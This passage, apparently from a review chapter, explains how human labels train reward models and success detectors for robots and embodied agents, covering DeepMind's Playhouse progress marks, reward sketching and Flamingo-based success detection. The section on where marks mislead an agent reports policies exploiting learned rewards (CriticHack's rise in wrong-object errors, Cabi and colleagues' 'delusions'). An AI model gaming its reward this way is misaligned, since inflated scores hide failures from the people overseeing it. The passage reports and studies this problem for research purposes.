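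Cloning avoids the worst problem with descriptions because it needs no examples of failure. If a worker writes "close the drawer" about a clip in which the arm also reaches for a button, the policy learns a slightly odd way to close a drawer, but nothing in the training marks "reach for the button" as false. Paraphrases do no harm either, and they help the policy follow requests worded in different ways. However, the recorded actions have to be worth copying, which was true of people at play but not of LOReL's half-trained robot. A policy trained this way also can't detect whether it succeeded, and Lynch and Sermanet listed its inability to improve by itself as a limitation.

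Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, moved the method to real robot arms that push coloured blocks around a board. They also changed who chose the clips. Each of 64 crowd workers watched a recording of about ten minutes, picked out 24 behaviours, marked where each began and ended, and described it as a command. The team compared the results with descriptions of random clips and with the commands that people gave the robot in tests:

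| | Random clips | Clips chosen by workers | Commands in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed at an object or location | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| Several commands in one sentence | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

Much of the awkwardness in hindsight descriptions comes from where the clip is cut rather than from the writer. A clip that starts halfway through one push and ends halfway through the next has no good one-line description. Letting workers choose what to describe has a drawback for training reward models, because workers will tend to skip the aimless or botched stretches, which contain the failures these models need.

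The team trained its policy on 299,000 descriptions with 87,000 different wordings. Writing them took longer than collecting the recordings. Even with 16 workers for every robot, the described clips made up only 18% of the recorded hours when training began.

The main result, a 93.5% success rate over all 87,000 commands, is an estimate from 20 randomly drawn commands, each tried ten times. The reported 95% interval, 90.1% to 96.9%, is as wide as 200 independent trials would give. But some commands may be harder than others, so trials of the same command may not be independent, and the real uncertainty could be larger. The robot was still tested far more than LOReL's.

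### Human descriptions in recent robot data

By 2026 researchers had much more robot data, but the sentences attached to it had become a problem. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports one dataset with only 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes, and crowd-collected data with labels such as "Test run". The team used a vision-language model to rewrite the instructions, which doubled the number of unique ones.

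Poor human labels can also spoil the machine-written labels built on them. For *ProcVLM* (2026), people audited automatically generated descriptions of the steps in 92,465 recordings. A recording passed only if every description was right and every boundary between steps fell within a second of the correct time, and 49% passed. In DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, 33% passed, and the auditors often traced the failures to task instructions that were missing or too vague. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) proposes software for recordings in which the robot did something sensible but the attached instruction is wrong. The software flags likely mismatches and suggests a correction, so that the original human work isn't wasted.

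People now often write only a few descriptions and check the ones a model writes. In *Tiresias* (2026), people wrote instructions for 150 recordings, a model used these as examples to write instructions for the rest, and annotators compared each one with its video and corrected it. *D&A* (2026) withholds the task instruction from its describing model, because a describer who knows the intended task tends to report that it happened. LOReL's workers had no stated task that could bias them. But a describer who doesn't know the task may leave out the detail that decides success, for example by writing "open the drawer" when the task concerned the left drawer.

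Reward models now also rely less on descriptions alone. *Robometer* (2026) trains on more than a million recordings, using numerical progress labels and comparisons between recordings. Its data include real failed attempts, whereas Nair and colleagues had to create failures by pairing images with sentences that didn't match.

Annotators for *FLORA* (2026) described failures directly. For each recording of a two-armed robot, they listed the actions, gave each one's start and end time, and graded it as success, normal, suboptimal or failure. They had to describe the visible problem in any action they graded suboptimal or failure, and wrote nothing about actions that went normally. A *FLORA* annotator would mark a robot's missed grasp of a marker as a failure, whereas a LOReL worker who saw such a miss wrote "grasp next to the marker", and the recording became a training example of success at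 that instruction.

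## Marks of progress and error as a reward signal

*FLORA*'s annotators grade each of a robot's actions separately, so their labels show where an attempt went wrong. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected a simpler label of this kind in 2022. Raters placed progress marks on recordings from the Playhouse, the team trained a reward model on the marks, and the reward model then trained an agent. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the experiment, which ran in five steps:

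1. The team trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of one person instructing another.
2. People played the setter with this cloned agent as the solver.
3. Raters watched some of the recordings and marked moments of progress and error.
4. The team trained a reward model on the marks.
5. Starting from the cloned agent, the team trained a new agent by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, and continued the cloning alongside.

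Cloning came first because people can barely interact with an untrained agent, let alone judge it, as DeepMind explained in *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022).

### Comparing moments instead of episodes

Researchers who train on human preferences usually show a person two attempts and ask which is better. This suits language models, because a model can answer the same prompt twice. Two Playhouse episodes have much less in common, and the team likened choosing between them to comparing apples with oranges. In one episode, a setter may ask for a row of yellow fruit. In another, a different setter in a differently arranged house may ask how many chairs there are and then have the solver lift a toy boat.

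The team considered restoring the same starting state and having the setter attempt the same interaction twice. This is possible in a simulator, but with a physical robot somebody has to put every object back. Long interactions also diverge even from identical starts, because the setter responds differently once the agent has done something different, and the two recordings soon show different tasks.

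Raters compared moments within the same episode. A positive mark is treated as a preference for the situation after the mark over the situation before it. The house, setter and instruction are the same in both, so nobody has to decide whether a correct answer in one house is worth more than neatly lifting an object in another. However, the marks don't directly show which of two episodes went better.

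### What the raters marked

Raters watched each recording from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue beside it. They slid the mouse to move backwards and forwards through the recording, and clicked to place a mark. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

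Under a separate rule for speech, raters marked every utterance by the solver as positive if it was correct and relevant, and as negative otherwise. If the setter says "Put the ball in the box" and the solver asks "The white or the red one?", the question earns a positive mark. If the setter answers and the solver then says "Three beds", that remark earns a negative mark. An agent trained on these marks therefore has no reason to avoid asking for clarification.

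The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds. Setters gave about four instructions per episode, so each instruction received three or four marks, whereas a verdict would have been a single yes or no. Most episodes had only one rater (the average was 1.2), so the typical mark is one person's opinion.

Some of the marked episodes showed the cloned agent working alone. Others showed two people and contained long stretches of good behaviour. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent and took over when it failed, so the recording contained a mistake followed by its correction.

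### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The reward model adapts the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to analyse choices between pairs. The model gives each option a number called its utility, U. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change it.

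DeepMind's inter-temporal version replaces the two options with two moments in the same episode. Here U(t) is the network's output after it has received every image and message up to time t. For a moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss depends on the marks that the rater placed between them:

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
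| None | C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | No loss; training skips the pair |

The constant C sets the weight of the third row. These rules follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The main text combines the first two rows into one equation, but that equation has no minus sign before the logarithm, and for a positive mark it subtracts the later utility from the earlier one. Maximising it as an ordinary likelihood would train the network to prefer the moments before progress.

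Suppose the setter asks for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf. The solver picks up the duck at 10 seconds (positive mark), carries it into the pantry at 20 seconds (negative mark), and places it on the bedroom shelf at 30 seconds (positive mark). Partway through training, the network gives these utilities:

| Time | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s | 35 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

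Three pairs of moments have a single mark between them:

- From 5 to 15 seconds the mark is positive and the utility rises by 1.5, so the loss is −ln σ(1.5) = 0.20.
- From 15 to 25 seconds the mark is negative and the utility falls by 0.5, so the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47.
- From 25 to 35 seconds the mark is positive and the utility rises by 1.5, so the loss is again 0.20.

The other three pairs (5 and 25, 15 and 35, 5 and 35) have marks of both kinds between them, so they contribute nothing to the loss. The middle pair has the largest loss because the network's utility estimate falls only slightly during the detour, and training will make that drop larger. If the utility had risen by 0.5 during the detour, the pair's loss would have been 0.97.

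The squared penalty applies to stretches without marks. If the utility rises from 1.5 at 15 seconds to 1.7 at 18 seconds while the solver walks along with the duck, the penalty is C × 0.04. Without this term, the utility could drift between marks without penalty, and the agent would later receive reward for the drift. The ideal utility curve therefore resembles a staircase that steps up or down at each marked event.

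The height of a step mostly reflects how consistently raters gave an event the same sign. Suppose raters marked a type of event positively 90 times and negatively 10 times, and the network cannot tell the cases apart. The loss from those marks is lowest when the utility rises by ln(90/10), or 2.2. With 60 positive and 40 negative marks, the best rise is 0.4. When raters leave the event unmarked, the squared penalty pulls the step towards zero. The loss does not make steps taller for more important events. If everyone agrees that picking up the duck is progress, the agent may gain as much utility from that as from putting it on the shelf.

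### From utility to a trained agent

The agent's reward at each time step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(t+1) − U(t).

In the duck example, the rewards around the three marks add up to 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, respectively. Their total, 2.5, is the final utility minus the initial utility, because the intermediate utilities cancel. An agent that repeatedly picks up the duck and drops it therefore gains no net reward, as long as the utility returns to the same value each time.

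Gains and losses cancel exactly only if early and late rewards count equally. The team discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward 17 steps away counts for about half, and an early gain outweighs an equal later loss. The shaping reward that Goyal and colleagues used in Montezuma's Revenge includes the discount in the difference, and it is added to a separate reward for completing the task. DeepMind's agent had no separate reward, so the learned utility alone defined good performance.

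The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, plus one extra output for the utility, and started from the cloned agent's weights. While training it on the marks, the team also trained it to reproduce human actions and to recognise whether a view and an instruction belonged together. They found that both extra tasks improved the model.

The team added artificial errors to those that raters had marked. In each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced one of the solver's utterances with an unrelated one. If the swapped instruction is to count the chairs and the solver fetches a duck, its actions don't match the instruction, so the altered episode serves as a negative example. As with LOReL's constructed failures, a swapped instruction can happen to fit what the solver did, but the team judged that this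 almost never occurred. Here, the artificial errors were also used alongside millions of human marks.

The team again used setter replay, this time with Playhouse recordings, so the agent could practise only requests that someone had already made. The team also tried replacing the recordings with trained setters.

During this stage the agent continued to clone human recordings, which kept its behaviour from straying too far. The team found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed an additional penalty for departing from the cloned agent.

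As training went on, the agent collected more reward per episode, and it did so equally on replayed episodes held out of training, so it had not merely memorised particular houses and instructions. But the same reward model scored both sets, so this result doesn't show whether the scores were right.

Evidence about the scores comes from a few examples. When a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up and placed a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another episode, the team replaced the agent's correct answer with wrong ones. The reward turned negative, but less so for a plausible wrong answer than for an incoherent one.

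### What the agent gained

The clearest improvement came on a scripted test called "Position", in which the agent is told to "Put X next to Y" and a program checks the result. The cloned agent stopped improving on this test after about 700,000 training updates. Reinforcement learning on the marks then roughly doubled its success rate, although the agent never received the program's result as a reward. The agent trained on the marks also beat the cloned agent on the other five scripted tests. A larger cloned agent, with 165 million parameters instead of 71 million, still did worse, so the agent learned something from the marks that the larger one did not learn by imitating the recordings.

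People then played the setter with the new agent for five minutes at a time and judged whether it had done what they asked. It succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, and DeepMind's summary uses 92%. Either figure implies that people playing the solver succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished tasks sooner than the cloned agent, especially when it had to move or handle something.

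The live test may understate the difference between the two agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reported that setters give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which would have helped the cloned agent.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for following instructions, and the team did not establish why. The training settings may have contributed, since updates to the agent's language had a fifth of the weight of updates to its movements, and the penalty on deciding when to speak also limited change. Marks may also add less for questions. A rater can mark several events when the agent carries a duck to a shelf, but an answer is usually one utterance with one mark, which is hardly more informative than a verdict.

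The team also trained an autoregressive model, which predicts each label partly from the labels before it, to predict at every time step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The model's sampled predictions (+1, −1 or 0) served directly as the reward. The resulting agent was better than the one trained by cloning but significantly worse than the one trained with the inter-temporal model.

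Imprecise click timing is a likely reason, though the team did not test this. At 30 steps per second, a five-minute episode has 9,000 steps and about 14 marks, and a rater may easily click half a second late. The autoregressive model must predict the exact step of each click. In the inter-temporal model, a late click still falls between most of the same pairs of moments, so it changes few of the comparisons.

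### Marks against scripted rewards

The agents that did well on scripted tasks but badly on people's requests learned through the same mixture of cloning and reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from scripts. They practised the six scripted tasks: going somewhere, lifting, positioning, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether an object exists. The same kind of program that rewarded them in training later tested them, so their reward was perfect for the purposes of the test.

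The team then tested the agents on requests that people had made, drawing 162 scenarios for the Standardised Test Suite from episodes in which setters had tried to find requests that would be hard for the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agents with scripted rewards scored poorly. The agent trained on marks scored significantly better than the cloned agent and also better than the larger cloned agent.

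Training on human marks improved performance on scripted tests that the agent had never been rewarded for passing, but training on scripted rewards did not prepare an agent for what people asked. The team wrote that agents trained on scripted rewards struggle when interacting with humans. The evidence it cites is this test, which used recorded requests rather than live conversation.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's source, because the instructions also differed. Agents with scripted rewards practised on sentences produced from templates, while the agent trained on marks practised on sentences that people had typed. The team tentatively suggested that the scripted agents could not generalise to the variety of human requests. If so, narrow practice would be as much at fault as bad reward. The team did not test an agent that practised on the template sentences and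 got its reward from the marks. If such an agent also did poorly on human requests, the variety of the instructions would explain most of the difference.

For anyone choosing how to train an agent, however, the two are hard to separate. A script can reward only the requests its programmer foresaw, so an agent with scripted rewards has to practise on a narrow set. A reward model trained on marks can also score requests nobody planned for, which makes it possible for the agent to practise on human instructions.

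Scripts can also give wrong results on the tasks they were written for. An agent trained on the Playroom's script for "near" would learn the programmer's one-metre limit, which did not always match people's judgement.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* measured how well scripted tests predict the results of live sessions with people. The team ranked its agents by each measure and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with live sessions was 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.81 for human judgements of recorded scenarios. The scripted scores were least informative once agents had become fairly competent, so they can help identify a bad agent but are a poor guide for choosing between two good ones. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that still distinguishes between agents when both are good.

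### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model trained on one agent's behaviour may fail to recognise the new successes and mistakes of a better agent. The team used a single type of task to test whether new marks would help. Setters saw the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower" and chose details such as which objects to use and where to build.

In the first round, people recorded 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent. Raters marked them, and the team trained a reward model and then an agent. In the second round, people recorded another 66,000 episodes with that new agent. The team trained the reward model on the marks from both rounds and used it to train another agent. People judged the results on a separate set of tower-building scenarios, and DeepMind gives these success rates:

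| Builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The second round added 15 points, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from marking a better agent's behaviour, because the round 2 reward model also had more than twice as much data. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to train another agent on 121,000 episodes that all showed the cloned agent. The team acknowledged that it did not know how performance depends on the amount of data.

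Stacking objects with a virtual robot is awkward, and participants differed in how well they handled the controls, which affects the human score. On an earlier set of scenarios covering many kinds of request, the average participant scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. Some of the average participant's apparent failures were due to strict or mistaken judges. The second-round agent was better than the average participant at building towers, but the result does not show that it was better than a practised one. Reaching this result took a third as many episodes as the team had marked for the whole range of Playhouse requests.

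### Where marks can mislead an agent

The team described its reward model as local, meaning its scores are useful only for behaviour close to what raters have seen. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent away from that behaviour and towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour the model overrates. The tower experiment suggests a remedy, but people have to keep supplying marks for as long as the agent keeps changing.

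Recent work on robots supports the concern. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and noted that Bradley-Terry utilities are meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons. They also cite CriticHack, a benchmark in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward could increase both its successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object. The success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-object errors.

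Marks can also make an agent short-sighted. Raters tend to mark what they can judge immediately, and the model weights every mark equally. The team warned that an agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as an error, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Suppose the bedroom shelf is full, so the solver has to take a toy down before it can put the duck there. The guidance for raters lists picking up an object that isn't the duck as an example of a negative event. A thoughtful rater would see why the solver moved the toy, but one working quickly might follow the guidance literally and mark an error. Many such marks would teach the agent not to clear the shelf.

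As a solution, the team proposed collecting judgements about longer stretches of interaction. These judgements would cover consequences that a mark on a single moment misses, but each would take longer to make and there would be fewer to learn from.

### Reward sketching

Marks are a simplified form of the success curves that the Interactive Agents Team abandoned in 2020. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had already used such curves successfully for a robot arm at DeepMind. In reward sketching, an annotator moves through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show progress towards one task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, with the top of the scale reserved for success. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute. Annotators agreed well on which of two frames in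 an episode was better but used different scales, so the researchers trained the reward model mainly on order. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model's output for it must be at least 0.1 higher, and the loss is any shortfall. For frames sketched at 0.3 and 0.7, outputs of 0.50 and 0.55 give a loss of 0.05. A second loss pushes the output above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for the rest. DeepMind's later model has no equivalent of this second loss, so a high utility in the Playhouse does not guarantee that the task is done.

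Sketching took far fewer episodes: 894 for lifting a green object and 1,201 for stacking. The trained robot succeeded in 80% of lifts and 60% of stacks under normal test conditions. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because each sketched reward model served one task, whereas the Playhouse model had to interpret any instruction. Cabi and colleagues also found that early policies exploited high scores the reward model gave to unwanted behaviour, which they called "delusions". Annotators sketched some of these episodes and the researchers retrained the model. Two or three cycles were typically enough. The method suits tasks in which a person can reliably say which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues thought it would be difficult to use for walking, which is repetitive, or for tasks in which speed matters.

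### Marks for real robots in 2026

Many current reward models for robots are trained on progress labels based on elapsed time, with no annotator involved. For example, a frame halfway through a successful demonstration is labeled 50%. A model trained this way can learn that later frames are better, whatever happens in them. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, the scores within an attempt tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. Negative marks help correct this because they identify later moments that are worse than earlier ones.

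Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, combined the two. People and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, separately annotated recordings of robots for moments when progress stalled, was lost or recovered. If a cup slips out of the gripper and the robot picks it up again, the frames after the slip must score lower than those before it and those after the recovery. The definition of lost progress is stricter than DeepMind's definition of an error. A missed grasp counts only if the robot was already holding the object, whereas a Playhouse rater would give a negative mark for wandering into the wrong room even before the solver had achieved anything.

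Nie and colleagues also ran a comparison that DeepMind had not. DeepMind's case against comparing whole episodes rested on its experience with open-ended interactions. On four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues started from a reward model with clock labels and added either preferences between whole recordings or comparisons within a recording, using the same additional recordings. They measured the robot's average success over the course of training:

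| Labels for the reward model | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Clock only | 19.6% |
| Clock and preferences between recordings | 19.4% |
| Clock and comparisons within recordings | 36.7% |

Their explanation differs from the argument that unlike episodes are hard to compare. The reward depends on how progress changes from one moment to the next, and a preference for one whole recording doesn't show when that recording became the better one. It also doesn't show the good moves in a failed attempt or the mistakes, such as a dropped cup, in a successful one. If this is right, marks within an episode have an advantage even when two episodes are easy to compare. The evidence is narrow, covering four tasks in one simulator, though the difference is large.

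The comparisons did not work well by themselves. A reward model that continued training without clock labels satisfied more of the comparisons than any other version (59%), but its output varied by only 0.002 within an episode on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a robot almost no guidance. In this method, a comparison after a setback adds nothing to the loss once the gap between the two outputs reaches a set margin. DeepMind's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, which may be why its model worked without clock labels.

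Nie and colleagues also kept a separate reward for completing the task and added the discounted change in predicted progress to it. Errors in the progress model can then slow a robot's learning, but they are less likely to change its goal. On three real insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, robots reached 60.0% success after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for robots using progress scores from *Robometer*. Adapting the model to each task took five successful and five flawed recordings, and a person annotated the flawed ones in about a minute. The model had already trained on about 20,000 hours of other video, so this result does not show that a minute of annotation could have replaced DeepMind's five million marks.

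Even accurate progress scores don't establish whether an attempt succeeded. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robots, used a reward model to estimate how far the robot policy π₀.₅ got in a set of real-world tasks. By that estimate, the policy got at least halfway in 61% of its attempts and at least three quarters of the way in 39%, but completed the task in only 17%.

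## Verdicts of success and the detectors trained on them

A success verdict records whether an agent achieved its goal, which progress scores can leave unclear. By 2020, DeepMind researchers were training networks to predict these verdicts, mainly as a cheaper way to compare agents. They hoped to use the networks as a reward later.

### Detectors trained on recordings of people

The raters who scored Playroom recordings also supplied the training data for an early success detector, which *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls an evaluation model. The detector receives the instruction and 32 images, evenly spaced from the instruction to the end of the episode. It outputs the probability that the solver succeeded. If several raters had judged an episode, the team used the majority verdict.

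The team trained this detector only on recordings of people following instructions. About 93% of those recordings were successes, so the team filled half of every training batch with failures, which made each failure appear about 14 times as often as each success. The team also paired some successful recordings with the wrong instruction and trained the network to recognise the mismatch.

The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 82.17% on recordings of people but only 62.47% on recordings of the best agent. Human raters averaged 90.24% on a mixture of the two. The detector's accuracy may have dropped because recordings of people contain few failures and success nearly always comes near the end, while agent episodes ran for a fixed two minutes and success tended to come earlier. Another version, trained to also predict the moment of success, scored about the same overall. An early detector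 for answers to questions was worse and overestimated how often agents succeeded, probably because people had given few wrong answers in the training data.

The detector nevertheless ranked agents well. Its estimates of their success rates agreed closely with the human ones (R² = 0.923), and the trend line had a slope near 1. This is surprising for a detector that was often wrong about single attempts. The success rate that a detector reports is

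reported rate = f + (s − f) × true rate,

where s is the share of successes it labels "yes" and f is the share of failures it labels "yes". Balanced accuracy, b, fixes the difference between them, because s − f = 2b − 1. At 62.47% the difference is 0.25. If s and f were the same for every agent, an agent that was really 20 points better would appear only 5 points better. The slope near 1 therefore means that the detector's error rates varied between agents. It may, for example, have rejected the aimless attempts of weak agents more reliably than the near misses of good ones. A detector like this can separate a bad agent from a good one, but reinforcement learning needs it to separate the good and bad attempts of a single agent.

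### Turning one recording into several questions

Du and colleagues changed both the training data and the network. Their method, SuccessVQA, treats success detection as visual question answering. They used Flamingo, a large DeepMind vision-language model pretrained on a huge variety of images, video and text. They hoped this pretraining would help it judge tasks that no rater had labelled.

Suppose a setter asks for a cactus to the left of the sofa, and the recording of the agent's attempt lasts 633 frames, or 21 seconds. It becomes training data as follows:

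1. Three raters watch the recording. Two mark a success, at 10 and 11 seconds, and the third marks a failure. The majority verdict is success.
2. The point of success is the median of the marks from raters who saw a success, which here is 10.5 seconds. Every later frame also counts as successful.
3. The software cuts the recording into three clips of 211 frames that do not overlap. It keeps one frame per second, which leaves eight frames in each clip, the length that Flamingo had trained on.
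4. Each clip gets the same question, "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"
5. The answer is "yes" if the clip ends in successful frames and "no" otherwise. The first clip ends at 7 seconds, so its answer is "no". The other two clips end after the point of success, so their answer is "yes".

The marked moment makes the first clip useful. The clip may show the agent carrying the cactus towards the sofa, which looks much like success but isn't. LOReL had to construct its failures from mismatched descriptions, whereas here a successful recording also provides a real example of a goal not yet achieved.

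The procedure also introduces some errors. If a rater clicks a second late, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the mark falls into the next clip and mislabels the earlier one. The third clip is a "yes" even if the agent has turned away from the sofa and the cactus is out of view. When one rater in three sees a failure, the majority vote discards that judgment, so the network learns from a doubtful success exactly as it does from an obvious one.

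Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo. They adjusted the layers that process images and connect them with text, and left the language layers unchanged.

At test time the model answers the question for each clip separately. In the household, an episode counts as a success if the model answers "yes" for any clip. This rule suits tasks such as touching a candle with a pillow, which leave no lasting trace. But it also counts an episode in which the agent puts a cactus in place and then knocks it over, and it gives the detector more chances to be wrong in longer episodes. If the detector wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of clips and its errors are independent, it will wrongly accept 14% of failed episodes with three clips and 40% of those with ten.

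### New agents and new tasks in the household

Many of the household verdicts came from the Standardised Test Suite. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes how the software replays the first part of a recorded episode, forcing the agent to repeat the original solver's actions. At a chosen point, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over while the setter stands still. Raters then judge how the agent continued.

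The training data combined these episodes with recordings of human interactions. It totaled 546,887 trajectories and 1,421,111 clips, collected between September 2021 and April 2022. Du and colleagues used only tasks that required movement and left out questions the agent had to answer in words. Unlike the 2020 training data, this set contained many attempts by agents, including failures.

They compared Flamingo with a purpose-built detector that DeepMind had developed separately for the test suite. It closely resembles the 2020 detector, with 32 images from the whole episode and a text component that learned its vocabulary from the household data. Both detectors trained on the same verdicts, and both faced three tests:

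| Test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, unseen tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The figures are balanced accuracies for whole episodes, on which humans score about 88%. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50% in 2023, which is no better than chance, so it needed fine-tuning on human verdicts to be useful for this purpose.

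Both detectors performed no worse on new agents, which matters because training keeps changing an agent's behaviour. They also handled new wordings of familiar tasks, which appear in the first two tests.

Unfamiliar tasks were far harder. In training, agents had arranged objects in an arc or a triangle, and in the last test they had to arrange them in a square. Other requests involved a toy bird or the verb "hit", neither of which appeared in the training instructions. The purpose-built detector did no better than guessing. It had learned language from the household data alone, so it had no information about words absent from that data. Flamingo's language layers had already been trained on such words, which may explain its advantage. However, the two detectors also differ in size, architecture and how they divide up an episode. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers would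 have needed to train the same network from scratch.

The last row of the table matters most for open-ended goals. People can ask for anything in the Playhouse, and an agent that invents its own goals will regularly attempt things that no rater has judged. IMAGINE relied on its goal-achievement function to judge such attempts when it practised goals that its partner had never described. If a detector works only on tasks that people have already labelled, people still have to judge attempts at each new task.

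A balanced accuracy of 59.3% is statistically well above chance, but a detector with that accuracy would provide a poor reward. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts at new tasks, and the detector correctly classifies 59.3% of both the successes and the failures. It will output "yes" for about 12 successes and 33 failures, so only 27% of its "yes" outputs will be correct, compared with 20% for random outputs. With an accuracy of 85%, it would output "yes" for 17 successes and 12 failures, and 59% of those outputs would be correct. The real balance between the two kinds of error may differ, but rewarding an agent mostly for failures is a serious problem under any plausible split.

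### Gears, cameras and unfamiliar objects

The second experiment kept the tasks the same but changed what the camera recorded. Human operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations by controlling a robot arm to insert or remove a small, medium or large gear. Annotators judged every recording against all six tasks. They labelled each frame by whether the task was complete in it, so the label went back to failure if the gear came out again.

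Because these labels describe a state, the rule for success can be stricter than the one in the household. An episode succeeds only if the detector classifies the task as incomplete in the first clip and complete in the last, so it counts as a failure if the operator inserts a gear and then dislodges it.

The purpose-built alternative was a set of six small image classifiers, one for each task, which judged single frames. One Flamingo model handled all six tasks. The table gives balanced accuracies, with the purpose-built classifier first and Flamingo second:

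| Task | Familiar conditions | New camera angle | Added objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.0% | 88.8% / 96.1% |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4% / 94.4% | 53.1% / 89.8% | 85.0% / 95.6% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% / 95.0% | 50.9% / 89.7% | 71.8% / 90.6% |
| Remove small gear | 97.3% / 82.1% | 85.8% / 76.7% | 93.6% / 82.4% |
| Remove medium gear | 98.7% / 83.4% | 53.8% / 75.9% | 93.8% / 83.6% |
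| Remove large gear | 98.4% / 87.2% | 72.8% / 79.4% | 92.4% / 84.7% |

In familiar conditions, the small classifiers did better on every task. But these figures overstate the performance of both kinds of detector, because the test set contained all the training episodes and only 2,076 others. They mostly measure how well each detector fitted recordings it had trained on.

The other two columns are better evidence. When the images came from a camera at the back of the basket, the accuracy of three of the six small classifiers fell to around 50%, while Flamingo lost less than ten points on every task. Adding two pegs and a board to the scene hurt the small classifiers less. They remained better than Flamingo at judging removals but were worse at judging insertions. Flamingo's accuracy was therefore less sensitive to changes in the scene, but it was not always higher.

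Flamingo's weakness on removals may come from the training data, which had five times as many examples of insertion. Because the two tasks are opposites, a single model trained on both may have favoured the more common one. A smaller experiment fits this explanation. When Du and colleagues trained on only 100 to 200 episodes per task, Flamingo's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 86.7% on removing the medium gear and fell from 96.0% to 77.6% on inserting the small gear. With so little data, Flamingo was more accurate than the small classifiers on all three insertions and less accurate on all three removals.

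Later detectors still do better in familiar settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a much larger model reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a familiar type of robot, but 78.2% on robots and laboratories absent from its robot-specific training.

### First-person videos of people

Du and colleagues also tested Flamingo on Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras while washing dishes, gardening and doing other everyday tasks. Without fine-tuning, the model's balanced accuracy was 50% with no examples in the prompt and 52% with four. After fine-tuning, it reached 62% on clips from unseen videos and 99% on the training clips. The gap suggests that it had largely memorised the training videos and learned little about what makes an action successful.

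Ego4D's annotators had described each action and marked the frame in which an object began to change, such as when a scoop starts to lift ice cream, but they had not judged whether the action succeeded. The researchers treated the marked frame as the moment of success and used the seconds before the action as negative examples. They had a model turn each description into a question, such as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?"

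In these data, therefore, "no" means that the person had not done the task yet. The clips do not show anyone trying and failing, but a detector has to recognise failed attempts by an agent. The 62% measures how well the model can tell before from after in unfamiliar kitchens and gardens, and it may be a poor guide to how well the model would recognise a failure such as a spilled scoop.

### Choosing recordings to learn from

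Du and colleagues tested the use of predicted verdicts in filtered behavioural cloning, where the detector labels recorded demonstrations of a task and a policy learns to copy only those labelled as successes. Policies trained on the demonstrations Flamingo selected succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the gear, with 20 trials per task. A person reset the gears by hand before each trial.

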